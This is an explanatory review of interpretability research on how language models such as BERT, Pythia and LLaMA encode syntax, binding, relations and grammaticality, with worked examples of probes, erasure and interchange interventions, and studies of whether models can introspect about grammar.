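| Property erased | Original method (%) | Mean projection (%) | LEACE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 8.7 (random: 4.7) | 79.5 (random: 94.0) | 86.8 (random: 93.7) |
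| Fine parts of speech | 14.6 (random: 4.9) | 65.4 (random: 93.9) | 71.0 (random: 94.0) |
| Coarse parts of speech | 73.0 (random: 90.2) | 86.9 (random: 94.1) | 90.2 (random: 94.0) |

With the original method, random removal did more damage than targeted removal for two of the three properties, so most of the apparent effect of dependency labels was collateral damage. The gentler methods still show an effect of roughly 7 to 15 points, which is much more believable than the original drop of 87 points.

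In a second control, researchers add the correct label back to each altered vector and retrain the output layer. If the label was the only information missing, accuracy should recover. For dependency labels, it recovered to about 97% after the gentler methods and 87% after the original one.

Even a clean erasure can be hard to interpret. A drop in the model's accuracy may come from losing information that merely correlates with the property, such as a word's position in the sentence. A small drop doesn't prove that the model doesn't use the property, because later layers can rebuild it. When Elazar and colleagues erased coarse parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, with all words visible, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy.

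### Editing activations towards another parse

Erasure can show that a model needs some information, but not whether it uses that information as grammar requires. In a more precise test, researchers change the structure and predict which word should become more likely.

Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021), in *What if This Modified That?*, used the structural probe to make such changes. They started from BERT's actual activations z and a target tree, kept the trained probe fixed, and adjusted the activations step by step to reduce the probe's loss L on that tree:

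z′ ← z′ − η ∇L(z′)

Here ∇L is the direction in which the loss rises fastest and η sets the size of each step. When the loss stopped improving, they passed the edited activations through BERT's remaining layers.

In the running example, with the verb hidden, the target tree could attach the verb to "cabinet" instead of "keys". If BERT uses the tree to choose the verb, "is" should become more likely. But no English speaker would parse the sentence that way, so a change in the output might simply be BERT's response to nonsense. Tucker and colleagues avoided this by using sentences with two valid parses, such as this one:

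The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling.

If "the boy and the dog" is a single phrase, the missing word should be "were", since the woman saw that both were falling. If "the dog" begins a new clause, the missing word should be "was". For 243 such sentences, Tucker and colleagues edited the activations towards each parse in turn and compared the total probability of "were" and "are" with that of "was" and "is".

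The distance probes worked as predicted, and the best results came from a version with three layers instead of a single matrix. For edits at any layer from 4 to 21, plural verbs were more likely after editing towards the plural parse than after editing towards the singular parse. The edits also shifted BERT's predictions as expected in a second set of sentences, such as "When the dog scratched the vet ___ ran", where one parse calls for a word like "she" and the other for a word like "immediately".

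This is unusually direct evidence that a model uses something like the distances in a structural probe, because the edits target the distances themselves. It also complicates the advice to prefer simple probes, because BERT responded more strongly to the changes that the more flexible probes found.

Two other results limit the conclusion. Edits based on the depth probe had no consistent effect, although that probe also scored well on ordinary sentences. Tucker and colleagues also repeated the experiment on a BERT model further trained to answer questions, asking it who had the telescope after sentences like "The girl saw the boy with the telescope". Edits based on any of the probes failed to work reliably. The edited activations had the intended trees according to the probe, but the model's answers hardly followed them. Probes found the same kind of structure in both models, but only one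 model clearly used it.

### Swapping number between two sentences

An interchange intervention replaces part of an activation from one sentence, the base, with the corresponding part from another, the source. For example, the base could be "The keys to the cabinet" and the source "The key to the cabinet". The simplest version copies the whole vector at "cabinet" from source to base, but this copies every other difference between the two sentences along with the subject's number.

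Distributed alignment search, which Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed, narrows the swap to a subspace. In the one-dimensional version, this is a single direction a, and the new vector is

b′ = b + (s·a − b·a)a

where b is the base vector and s the source vector. With the same numbers as before, b is (5, 0) and s is (1, −4.5). Their values along a are 3 and −3, so the swap subtracts 6a from b and gives (1.4, −4.8). This vector has the source's value along a, and everything perpendicular to a is as it was in the base.

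If a carries number, "is" should now be more likely than "are", even though the sentence still begins with "The keys". Swapping in the other direction should make "are" more likely after "The key to the cabinet". Erasure doesn't allow this kind of prediction, because it removes the distinction without supplying a new value.

An algorithm searches for the direction a while the language model's weights stay fixed. It starts with an initial direction, performs swaps on many pairs of sentences, and adjusts the direction to make the source's verb more probable. Researchers often measure the result by how much the odds change. Suppose "are" is 8 times as likely as "is" before the swap, and "is" is 3 times as likely as "are" afterwards. The odds have changed by a factor of 24, and the usual score is the natural logarithm of this number, about 3.2.

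A successful swap would show that the model uses the number stored at "cabinet" when it chooses the verb, but not that it used a dependency tree to work out that the number should come from "keys". To show that, researchers have to trace the information back to its source.

### From a direction to a circuit

A circuit is a set of connected components that carry out an identifiable computation. In the running example, a simple circuit might begin with an early MLP that marks "keys" as a plural subject. An attention head at "cabinet" would then copy that mark from "keys", and later MLPs would use it to raise the probability of "are". Disabling these components should stop the model from making the verb agree with its subject, which it should still do if everything else is disabled instead.

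Graichen and colleagues report that in 2024 Javier Ferrando and Marta Costa-jussà identified a mechanism that Gemma 2B uses for subject–verb agreement in both English and Spanish. Ferrando and Costa-jussà tested it by pushing the activations for Spanish sentences in the direction of English ones, changing only the components they had identified. The predicted Spanish verb changed number. In a Spanish version of the running example, "Las llaves del armario", the verb would switch from "están" to "está".

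This is stronger evidence than a probe that works in both languages, because the English direction changes what the model does in Spanish. It also fits Brinkmann and colleagues' finding that languages share grammatical features. But it mainly concerns how the model uses grammatical number after determining it. How the model picks out "llaves" and ignores "armario" is a separate question, and Timkey and Linzen's experiment showed that knowing which heads attend to subjects doesn't answer it.

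### One mechanism for questions and relative clauses

In "I know who the man liked", "who" is the object of "liked" although it comes before the verb. Linguists call "who" the filler for the gap after "liked". Relative clauses such as "the boy who the man liked" and clefts such as "It was the boy that the man liked" have the same arrangement. Most theories of grammar treat these as variations on one structure, which gives linguists a good reason to look for shared mechanisms in a model, although the model could have learned each construction separately.

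Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, tested this with distributed alignment search on seven constructions. Their sentences came in pairs such as "I know who the man liked" and "I know that the man liked". The first can end there, so a full stop is likely, but the second needs an object, such as "him". They looked for a direction where swapping the value from the first sentence into the second made the full stop more likely.

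Boguraev and colleagues learned the direction from six constructions and tested it on the seventh. If the model handled each construction separately, the direction should fail on the seventh. They used three Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters and included two controls. The first was subject–verb agreement, which also connects distant words but involves no gap. The second contrasted verbs like "ran", which need no object, with verbs like "liked". This second control has the same possible next words as the main experiment, so it would show whether the direction simply made full stops more likely.

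In sentences with one clause, the directions transferred significantly better to the held-out construction than to either control at every position tested. Transfer was weaker for embedded questions and relative clauses than for the other constructions, and stronger when both sentences had the same kind of filler, either a person ("who") or a thing ("what"). Grammar treats these two kinds alike, so the model's mechanism is less abstract than the linguists' rule. The mechanism also didn't seem to carry over between sentences with one clause and sentences with two.

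Desai and Nair (2026), in *Filling in the Mechanisms*, applied the method to a much smaller model trained on about 100 million words, roughly what an English-speaking child has heard by age 12. They compared questions, which are common, with sentences like "The author, the teacher liked", which children almost never hear. They again found signs of a shared mechanism that depended on the particular words. The model needed far more text than children do, since some studies find that children are sensitive to these structures at 18 months.

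Swapping a direction shows that the model stores similar information for different constructions, but different components might have put it there. Kumon and Yanaka avoided this problem by copying the outputs of individual components, and traced the path around the three shared attention heads in Pythia 1B. MLPs in the early layers process the filler, the three heads carry the result to the verb, and later MLPs turn it into a prediction. Control sentences about capital cities, where the model has to connect "Paris" with "France" across a similar distance, produced a different pattern.

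The mechanism developed earlier in training for some constructions than for others. For embedded questions, the effects in the residual stream were close to their final strength after 4,000 of 143,000 training steps. For pseudo-clefts such as "Who the man liked was …", which are about 15 times rarer, the effects had not reached that strength even after 10,000 steps. The model nevertheless ended up using the same heads for both constructions.

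Kumon and Yanaka's study also casts some doubt on distributed alignment search, the method Boguraev and colleagues used. Kumon and Yanaka trained it on 200 examples of each construction and tested it on sentences with entirely new words and a different template. The learned directions worked much less well on these sentences, which suggests that they had partly adapted to the training vocabulary. Copying the components' outputs gave consistent results on old and new sentences, as we would expect, because this method involves no training. In a small test on 20 naturally occurring sentences, the model used the same heads.

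The more robust method also supports the claim of a shared mechanism, so the claim holds despite this criticism. The exact size of the transfer between constructions is less certain.

### Activations that no sentence would produce

In all these experiments, the altered activation may be one that the model would never produce by itself. Later layers might then react to the strangeness of the input, which would reveal little about normal processing. The erased vectors in the example above were neither singular nor plural, and perhaps no real sentence leads to such a vector. Kryvosheieva and colleagues showed that this can matter, because the gap between agreement units and random units shrank when they set the units to an average value instead of zero.

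Removing 41 random directions from BERT's vectors is only a partial control for general damage. It removes as many directions as the real erasure but usually changes the vectors less, because activations vary little along most random directions. Returning the correct labels is a useful second check, since labels alone shouldn't repair general damage. But this involves retraining the output layer, which might learn to work around some of the damage.

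Interchange interventions are safer in one respect, because the inserted value comes from a real sentence. But its combination with the surrounding vectors may still be new. After the swap in the running example, the vector at "cabinet" indicates a singular subject while the vector at "keys" is still plural. Later attention heads can read both vectors, which would not normally conflict.

Methods that search for an effective change need particular care because, with thousands of dimensions to choose from, they may find a direction that affects the output by a route the model doesn't normally use. Tucker and colleagues' comparison of two valid parses partly guards against this, because damage from the editing process should affect both versions about equally. The controls in Boguraev and colleagues' study serve a similar purpose, and tests on new words and templates can expose a direction that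 works only on the training sentences.

Researchers can also check whether an intervention improves behaviour that they did not use to find the component. Kumon and Yanaka multiplied the outputs of the three heads they had found by factors from 0.8 to 1.5 and tested Pythia 1B on BLiMP. Raising the factor above 1 improved accuracy on most of the sets with gaps and left the rest unchanged, mainly where accuracy was already near its maximum. These sets included kinds of gap that they had not used to find the heads. A general disturbance would be more likely to lower accuracy than to raise it where the hypothesis predicts an improvement.

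Accuracy on subject–verb agreement also rose, but only in sentences where another phrase separates the subject from the verb, as "to the cabinet" does. This seems to conflict with Boguraev and colleagues' finding that directions for gaps transferred poorly to agreement. Both results can be true if the same heads carry the two kinds of information in different directions. Kumon and Yanaka suggest that the heads may have a more general role in connecting words across a sentence's structure, which would help explain how a model finds "keys". Nobody has yet shown that the heads do this by following anything like a complete dependency tree.

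## How is meaning represented, and is it separate from syntax?

A dependency tree leaves out much of what a sentence means. "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse was chased by the cat" have different trees, since "cat" is the subject of one and "mouse" of the other, but the cat does the chasing in both. Researchers have looked inside language models for representations of semantic roles, which linguists use to describe who does what to whom. They have also looked for representations of which attribute belongs to which entity, such as who lives in which city, and of relations between entities, such as the one between a country and its capital.

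### Keeping two pairs apart

Given "Ann lives in Paris, Bo lives in Rome", a model can't work out where Ann lives from a list of the four names alone, because "Ann lives in Rome, Bo lives in Paris" gives the same list. It also can't have memorised the answer in training, since the pairing exists only in this text. Keeping track of which items belong together, such as Ann and Paris, is called binding.

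Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that a model adds a kind of tag, which they call a binding vector, to the vector of each entity:

vector at the k-th name = (vector for that name) + b_name(k)

vector at the k-th city = (vector for that city) + b_city(k)

The model tags "Ann" and "Paris" as pair 1, and "Bo" and "Rome" as pair 2. To answer a question about Ann, it finds the city whose tag matches hers.

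If this is right, swapping the tags of the two cities should make the model put Ann in Rome instead of Paris, even though the text is unchanged. Swapping them requires only the difference between the tags, Δ = b_city(2) − b_city(1). Feng and Steinhardt estimated it by averaging the vectors at the second place named over many texts and subtracting the average at the first. Because the places vary from text to text, their contributions roughly cancel.

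Here is an invented example in which the first number of each vector stands for the entity and the second for its tag. Δ is (0, 2), which is added to the first vector of a pair of names or cities and subtracted from the second:

| Tags exchanged | Ann | Paris | Bo | Rome | Where Ann lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1) | (4, 1) | (5, 3) | (7, 3) | Paris |
| Cities | (2, 1) | (4, 3) | (5, 3) | (7, 1) | Rome |
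| Names | (2, 3) | (4, 1) | (5, 1) | (7, 3) | Rome |
| Both | (2, 3) | (4, 3) | (5, 1) | (7, 1) | Paris |

Feng and Steinhardt ran this experiment on LLaMA-30B, a Meta model from 2023. Their texts placed one person in the capital of France, for example, and another in the capital of Thailand. With the activations unchanged, the model's answers agreed with the text at least 99% of the time. After they swapped the places' tags, agreement fell to between 0% and 3%, and swapping the names' tags had the same effect. Swapping both brought agreement back to at least 97%, which general damage to the activations could not explain. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

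The tags are also fairly general. In texts with three pairs, tags taken from a task about coloured shapes gave 71% accuracy on the capitals task, compared with 88% for tags from the capitals task itself and 33% for guessing. Feng and Steinhardt found the mechanism in every sufficiently large model they tested from the LLaMA and Pythia families, though one question-answering task used a different mechanism.

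Longer lists are more complicated. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied lists of up to 20 groups. Suppose the model reads "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea" and has to say what Tim loves. They replaced the vector at the last token with one from another text, in which Ann is second in the list and loves pie, and the question is about Ann. The answer then depends on what the inserted vector encodes:

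- "jam" if it encodes the second position in the list;
- "ale" if it encodes Ann, whose drink in the original text is ale;
- "pie" if it points directly to the word "pie".

In a small Gemma model with 20 groups, position decided the answer near the start and end of the list, but only about 20% of the time in the middle. The signal for position was blurred there, and the model often chose a neighbouring group. This fits Feng and Steinhardt's finding that models confuse tags that lie close together. The other two mechanisms partly make up for the blur. A formula that combined all three predicted the model's next-word probabilities with 95% agreement. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found a similar mixture of mechanisms in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

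### From pairs to propositions

If a model binds entities to attributes, a probe should be able to recover simple statements from its activations. *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2025) introduces probes that identify the entities and attributes at individual tokens and then match them. Given "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist", the probes are meant to recover WorksAs(Greg, nurse) and WorksAs(Laura, physicist).

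The probes were trained on simple templates, but they also worked on short stories and Spanish translations. They remained accurate when the model's answers misrepresented the text because of a malicious instruction in the prompt, a hidden trigger trained into the model, or gender bias. A model can apparently represent a text correctly and still answer wrongly. However, the probes choose from a fixed list of relations and properties, so they can't recover statements that fall outside it.

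Texts that describe changes are a harder case. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (Li, Nye and Andreas, 2021) probed two older models for the contents of beakers after a series of changes. But *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) reports that probes on Llama-3.1-70B detected no consistent record of the overall situation at the final token. The model may leave the relevant facts at the tokens where they appeared and collect them only when a question requires it.

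### Relations as linear maps

Binding covers facts that a text supplies. For facts learned in training, Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, asked how a model gets from a subject to an answer, such as from "Miles Davis" to "trumpet" after "Miles Davis plays the". Let s be the vector at the subject's last token in an earlier layer, and o the final vector from which the model predicts the next word. They tested whether one formula could replace all the computation in between:

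o ≈ βWs + b

The matrix W and the vector b are the same for every musician but differ between relations. Hernandez and colleagues calculated both from eight examples of a relation, rather than training them like a probe. For each example, they calculated how o would respond to a small change in s, then averaged the results to get W. W tends to underestimate how much o changes, so they corrected for this with the number β, which is above 1.

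The formula was tested on 47 relations, mainly in GPT-J. In 48% of them, it gave the same first token as the full model for a majority of subjects. It failed almost completely for some relations, and the worst results were for those whose answers are names of people or companies. For example, GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies, but no linear method matched the model on more than 6% of companies.

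We can also run the formula backwards to change an answer. Suppose each vector is a single number, β is 1, W is 2 and b is 1. If Miles Davis is at 3, the formula gives 2 × 3 + 1 = 7, which stands for "trumpet". To change the answer to "guitar", which is at 11, we have to move the subject by (11 − 7)/2 = 2. With real vectors, the change is W⁻¹(o′ − o), where o′ is the vector for the new answer. For almost all relations, such edits produced the intended answer more often than the formula had predicted the model's original answers. The linear map therefore captures something that the model uses, even where it approximates the whole computation poorly.

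Hernandez and colleagues also applied the map to prompts that state a falsehood twice, for example that England's capital is Oslo, and then start the same sentence again for the model to complete. GPT-J's most likely next word was the true answer only 2% of the time, but the map, applied to the vector at the last mention of the subject, ranked the true answer first 54% of the time. As with the propositional probes, the activations held correct information that the output did not reflect.

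Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, found that the formula's success varied just as widely between relations in the newer OLMo-3-7B, from 87.5% agreement for capitals to 7.5% for people's fathers. To explain this, they measured which words each subject's vector makes the model likely to produce after a neutral phrase, such as "France is known for". This measure uses no information about the relation, yet how highly it ranked the model's answers predicted how well the formula worked across 28 relations, with a correlation of 0.74. The formula seems to work largely when the answer is already prominent in the subject's vector, as Paris is in France's. Few people are known for who their father is, which may be why the formula does poorly on that relation.

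Some of the high scores are also less impressive than they look, because only the first token of an answer counts. When the model was asked which university a person attended, its first token was "University" for 54 of 91 people, and a formula can match that token without identifying any university. The wording of a question may matter less, since *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (2026) reports that rephrasing it affected linearity only slightly.

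### Does syntax come before meaning?

Language software once worked in stages. It labelled parts of speech, parsed the sentence, identified names, assigned semantic roles, and finally worked out which expressions referred to the same thing (coreference). In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) asked whether BERT's layers follow this order.

Edge probing turns different kinds of annotation into one type of task. A probe receives only the vectors for one or two stretches of text and has to predict a label. Given the vectors for "chased" and "the mouse", for example, it might have to predict that the mouse is being chased. Any information about the rest of the sentence has to come from those vectors.

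To locate this information, Tenney and colleagues trained a series of probes for each task. The first could use only the word vectors from before any context is added, the next could also use layer 1, and so on up to all 24 layers of BERT-large. They then averaged the layers at which the score improved, weighting each by the size of its improvement.

In an imaginary model with three layers, scores for parts of speech might rise from 80 to 88, 90 and 92, and scores for coreference from 40 to 44, 48 and 56. The average layer, weighted by the points each layer adds, is then (1 × 8 + 2 × 2 + 3 × 2)/12 = 1.5 for parts of speech and (1 × 4 + 2 × 4 + 3 × 8)/16 = 2.25 for coreference.

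In BERT, parts of speech came first, followed by phrases, dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. But this order is based on averages, so it doesn't imply separate stages. In the invented example, both tasks improve at every layer. Tenney and colleagues' results also point to overlap. Syntactic information was concentrated in a few layers, while some semantic information accumulated gradually across nearly all of them.

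Individual sentences could also depart from the order. In "he smoked Toronto in the playoffs", the probes first labelled "Toronto" as a place. They changed the label to an organisation (the sports team) only after identifying Toronto, in later layers, as the thing "smoked". A strict pipeline would have classified the name before assigning semantic roles.

### Removing the structure or the meaning

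*Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (Acevedo, Laio and Baroni, 2026) studied the overlap between syntax and meaning in DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters. It compared sentences that share a structure but not a meaning, such as "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" and "A clever fox hid behind a bush", and paraphrases that share a meaning but not a structure.

To isolate a structure, they averaged the vectors of other sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech. The meanings differ, so they should largely average out. To isolate a meaning, they averaged the vectors of a sentence's translations into six languages. They then removed the part of the original sentence's vector X that lies along the average S. Researchers use the same method to erase a property such as grammatical number from an activation.

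This erasure differs from subtracting S itself. If X is (0, 4) and S is (2, 0), X has no component along S, so the erasure leaves X unchanged. Subtracting S would give (−2, 4). Subtracting S from both sentences in a pair would add the same vector to each and make them look more alike than they are.

Acevedo and colleagues measured similarity by comparing nearest neighbours. If the traveler sentence is closest to some other sentence, the fox sentence should be close to that other sentence's partner. The score is 1 when the nearest neighbours always correspond and about 0 when they are unrelated.

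When the vectors of the last six tokens were placed end to end, pairs with the same structure scored above 0.7 at every layer. Paraphrases scored low in the early layers and high in the central ones, and dropped only at the last layer. The two smaller models behaved similarly, although meaning peaked much earlier in Gemma-3-12B. These results support part of the pipeline order, since meaning emerges later than structure, but structure doesn't fade when meaning emerges.

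The profile for structure may be flat partly because Acevedo and colleagues defined structure as a sequence of parts of speech, which contains much less information than a parse. Tenney and colleagues found that 89% of part-of-speech labels were correct before BERT had used any context. Acevedo and colleagues acknowledge that sentences with the same sequence can differ in structure. For example, the last phrase goes with the verb in "I ate the mango with a spoon" but with the noun in "I liked the twist in the plot". They checked examples by hand and found few such cases.

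Removing the average for structure greatly reduced the similarity between sentences with the same structure, and removing the average for meaning did the same for paraphrases. Removing the meaning average hardly affected structural similarity, but removing the structure average noticeably reduced the similarity between paraphrases, which suggests that the separation is mainly one-way.

Two further tests make the separation look cleaner. One trained a probe to identify a sentence's sequence of parts of speech, and the other checked whether a sentence's paraphrase was among the three sentences closest to it. The table gives the best result from any layer of DeepSeek-V3:

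| Removed from the sentence | Structure identified (%) | Paraphrase found (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85 | 85 |
| Its meaning | 85 | 66 |
| Its structure | 10 | 90 |
| The meaning of an unrelated sentence | 85 | 83 |
| An unrelated structure | 81 | 85 |

Removing structure made paraphrases slightly easier to find, although it had made them less similar on the other measure. One possible reason is that removing structure also removes a difference between a sentence and its paraphrase. The extent to which meaning depends on structure therefore varies with the measure.

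The two averages together account for at most about 40% of the squared length of the vectors in the central layers, and a sentence's meaning could still be identified 66% of the time after the meaning average was removed. The sentences had no more than ten words. Acevedo and colleagues did not test whether removing either average changes the text the model generates.

### Why meaning is harder to test

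A treebank gives a complete tree for every sentence, so researchers can score every link against an agreed target, though that target depends on the annotation scheme. No comparable annotation covers everything a sentence means, so each of these studies uses a substitute for part of the meaning, such as role labels, pairs of names and cities, the first token of an answer, or a paraphrase. Their scores can't be combined into one overall score for meaning comparable to UUAS for syntax.

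The substitutes are also imprecise. Acevedo and colleagues pair "We must carefully observe the rules" with "The rules must be followed with care", which omits who must follow them. If a model's vectors for the two sentences differ, that may reflect a real difference in meaning.

It is also hard to change a sentence's meaning without changing much else. Replacing "keys" with "key" changes little besides grammatical number, but most changes of meaning require different words, and a probe might respond only to the words. Binding is an exception, because swapping Ann's and Bo's cities changes the meaning while keeping every word. The binding experiments are therefore some of the clearest evidence about meaning, though they cover only a small part of it. Difficulties like these may contribute to the weaker results that Graichen and colleagues' review found where syntax and meaning interact.

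## Does asking a model about grammar reveal the grammar it uses?

Probing or editing a model requires access to its activations. Asking it a question is much easier, and anyone with a chatbot can do it. For "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", we could ask for three things:

- a judgement: "Is this sentence grammatical?"
- a parse: "What is the subject of 'are'?"
- a method: "How do you work out the subject?"

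Only the request for a method is about the model's computation. A model can judge or parse a sentence correctly through a process that it doesn't use when it writes its own sentences.

People also judge sentences without knowing how they do it. Most English speakers prefer "the big red ball" to "the red big ball", but few can state the rule. Linguists still rely heavily on such judgements, as Qiu, Duan and Cai (2024) note in *Evaluating Grammatical Well-Formedness in Large Language Models*. These linguists assume that a speaker's intuitions come from the rules that make up the speaker's knowledge of the language. Researchers can test a similar assumption about a language model by comparing its answers about sentences with the probabilities it assigns to them.

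### When the answer and the probability differ

*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) makes this comparison for six older models from the Flan-T5 and GPT-3 families. The direct method compares the probabilities of "are" and "is" after "The keys to the cabinet". The prompted method gives the model the same words, adds a question such as "What word is most likely to come next?", and compares the two probabilities again. If a model's answers perfectly reflected its predictions, both methods would give the same results.

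The experiments used four tasks: predicting the last word of a sentence, choosing the more plausible of two last words ("The archer released the arrow/interview"), judging a single sentence, and choosing the better of two sentences. The direct method nearly always scored highest, with a few exceptions in the two tasks about words. Models that beat chance answered questions about grammar more accurately when the prompt contained both sentences of a minimal pair than when it contained only one. The prompted and direct results agreed less as the task or the wording of the question became less like next-word prediction.

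This mattered because other researchers had drawn broad conclusions from prompted answers. Roni Katzir, for example, had asked ChatGPT which of two sentences was better formed, and used its answers to argue that language models are poor theories of human linguistic cognition. Hu and Levy reply that a wrong answer cannot show that a model lacks a piece of grammar, because the model may still assign a higher probability to the grammatical sentence. Hu and colleagues later gave the extreme example of a model trained on text without the word "grammatical". Such a model could learn as much about sentence structure as any other, yet be unable to answer a question that uses the word.

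Hu and Levy tried only three wordings per task and put no worked examples in their prompts, so better prompts might have narrowed the gap.

### Does a model know its own probabilities better than a twin would?

A model can answer a prompt correctly without drawing on its own probabilities. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) therefore tested whether models have privileged access to those probabilities in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*. They used 21 open models from the Llama, Qwen, OLMo and Mistral families, with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters.

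For grammar, they used 670 minimal pairs from BLiMP and 378 from articles in the journal *Linguistic Inquiry*. They measured each model's preference in two ways:

ΔDirect = log P(grammatical sentence) − log P(ungrammatical sentence)

ΔMeta = log P(answer naming the grammatical sentence) − log P(answer naming the ungrammatical one)

The possible answers were "1" and "2". Song and colleagues averaged ΔMeta over both orders of the sentences so that a general tendency to answer "1" would cancel out. One of their eight wordings of the question was "Which sentence are you, as a large language model, more likely to produce?"

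If model A has privileged access, its prompted answers should track its own probabilities better than those of a very similar model, B. An invented example with four minimal pairs shows why B has to be similar. A positive number means a preference for the grammatical sentence:

| Pair | ΔDirect for A | ΔDirect for B | ΔDirect for C | ΔMeta for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
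| 3 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 8 | 8 | 5 | 3 |

Every number is positive, so all three models prefer the right sentence every time, and A's prompted answers are 100% accurate. The correlation between A's prompted answers and A's own probabilities is 0.32, compared with 0.32 for B's probabilities and 0 for C's. A has no privileged access here, because B's probabilities predict A's answers as well as A's own do. Comparing A with C alone could have wrongly suggested that A has special knowledge of itself.

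If A's prompted scores were 1, 2, 3 and 4 instead, they would have a correlation of 1 with A's probabilities and 0.8 with B's. This gap would still not be conclusive, because A is more similar to itself than to B. Song and colleagues therefore estimated how much the correlation rises as two models become more similar, then looked for an additional rise when the answers and the probabilities came from the same model.

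### What the 21 models did

All the models Song and colleagues tested beat chance, both when the researchers compared probabilities and when they prompted the models. Models with fewer than 70 billion parameters were more accurate when the researchers compared probabilities, but the larger ones were more accurate when prompted. Hu and Levy's finding that comparing probabilities usually gives higher scores therefore doesn't hold for all newer models.

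High accuracy also inflates the agreement between the two methods. If each is right 90% of the time and their errors are unrelated, they will agree on 82% of pairs. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by giving 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Song and colleagues found a kappa of about 0.25. In the 90% example, that would mean agreement on 86.5% of pairs, slightly more than the 82% expected by chance.

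For the main test, they kept the 294 pairs on which at least 5% of the models disagreed, since pairs that every model gets right cannot distinguish between models. The correlation between prompted answers and probabilities never exceeded 0.25, even when both came from the same model. Pairing one model's answers with another's probabilities reliably lowered the correlation only when the two models were unrelated, and then by just 0.03.

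After accounting for how similar the models' probabilities were, Song and colleagues found that the correlation between a model's answers and its own probabilities was about 0.05 lower than they would expect from unrelated models or other members of the same family. If models had privileged access, the correlation should have been higher. The closest comparison was among OLMo models, some of which differed only in the random seed that set the order of their training data. A model's answers again matched its own probabilities no better than they matched the other models' probabilities.

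Judging grammar might require an unusually demanding kind of self-knowledge, so a second experiment asked models which of two words was the better, or more likely, continuation of a text. It used 1,000 items from each of four sources: Wikipedia, recent news, nonsense sentences and random strings of words. The nonsense and random items have no correct answer, so models could not agree on them just by all being right. The experiment again found no sign of privileged access in any of the four sets.

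Song and colleagues acknowledge that a null result cannot rule out introspection in other settings, such as in larger closed models, whose probabilities outsiders usually cannot obtain. They also gave the models no special training, whereas an earlier study found that models trained to predict their own behaviour predicted it better than other models could.

### Is string probability the wrong yardstick?

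An answer about grammar should depend only on grammar, but the probability a model assigns to a string also depends on the message the string conveys. A model's answers might therefore reflect its grammar accurately and still seem to fail Song and colleagues' test.

Their design partly deals with this objection. Minimal pairs largely cancel the effect of the message, and Hu and colleagues confirmed that differences in log probability within such pairs correlate with differences in human judgements. Any remaining effect should be about the same for A's probabilities as for those of a near-identical B. The objection is also weak against the word-prediction experiment, because next-word probabilities directly measure which word a model is more likely to produce.

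However, a model might contain a separate signal for grammaticality that string probability reflects only imperfectly. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, looked for such a signal in six models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. They took 50,000 sentences from the Penn Treebank and Project Gutenberg and made damaged copies by inserting random words, deleting words or shuffling five neighbouring words. For instance, "Have you been reading Spencer?" became "you reading Spencer Have been?" They then trained a linear probe on the last token's activation to tell the originals from the damaged copies.

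The table compares this probe with string probability, averaged per token, for Llama-3.1-8B, which Song and colleagues also tested. Ranges are 95% confidence intervals. In the last three rows, the score is the chance that a random grammatical sentence gets a higher value than a random ungrammatical one. Guessing would score 50% in every row.

| Test | String probability (%) | Probe (%) |
|---|---|---|
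| BLiMP, within minimal pairs | 78 | 84–85 |
| BLiMP, unpaired sentences | 60–61 | 76 |
| CoLA, a set of individually labelled sentences | 68–70 | 81–82 |
| SyntaxGym, a set of controlled test sentences | 51–55 | 61–66 |

The probe was not trained on the kinds of error in these tests, which are much subtler than random shuffling. Its advantage over string probability did not extend to every construction. It scored 94% against 82% on BLiMP's subject–verb agreement pairs, but 78% against 86% on ellipsis.

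When both sentences were grammatical but one described a less plausible event, as in "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle", the probe was worse than string probability at picking the more plausible one. We would want this from a measure of grammar. Across the six models and three English test sets, the correlation between probe scores and log probabilities ranged from 0.09 to 0.47. The two are not completely separate, though, since a second linear probe on activations from the same layer accounted for 51% to 73% of the variation in string probability.

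Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, tested more directly whether such a probe just measures probability. Their even simpler probe subtracts the average activation for ungrammatical sentences from the average for grammatical ones, and classifies a new sentence by whether its activation points towards the grammatical side. They trained it on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones, so a probe that relied on probability would have learned to treat improbable sentences as grammatical. Its average accuracy fell by no more than 3.2 percentage points in any of 25 models.

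Li and Kim also found that the signal appears at the word where a sentence goes wrong. In "These dogs likes to jump", their probes could detect the error at "likes" but not one token earlier. In the smaller models, however, string probability beat their probe on minimal pairs by up to 13 points. Some of the probes trained on grammar also picked up other properties, such as plausibility, succeeding in about 11% of such tests compared with 56% of tests on grammar, so the signal is mostly but not purely grammatical.

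### What this means for the test of privileged access

Song and colleagues treated string probability as the model's internal knowledge of grammar. If a model also has a separate signal for grammaticality, its prompted answers could draw on that signal and still match its string probabilities poorly. This possibility doesn't affect the word-prediction result, but it means the grammar experiment is evidence only against privileged access to string probabilities. Models may still be able to report the signal that the probes find.

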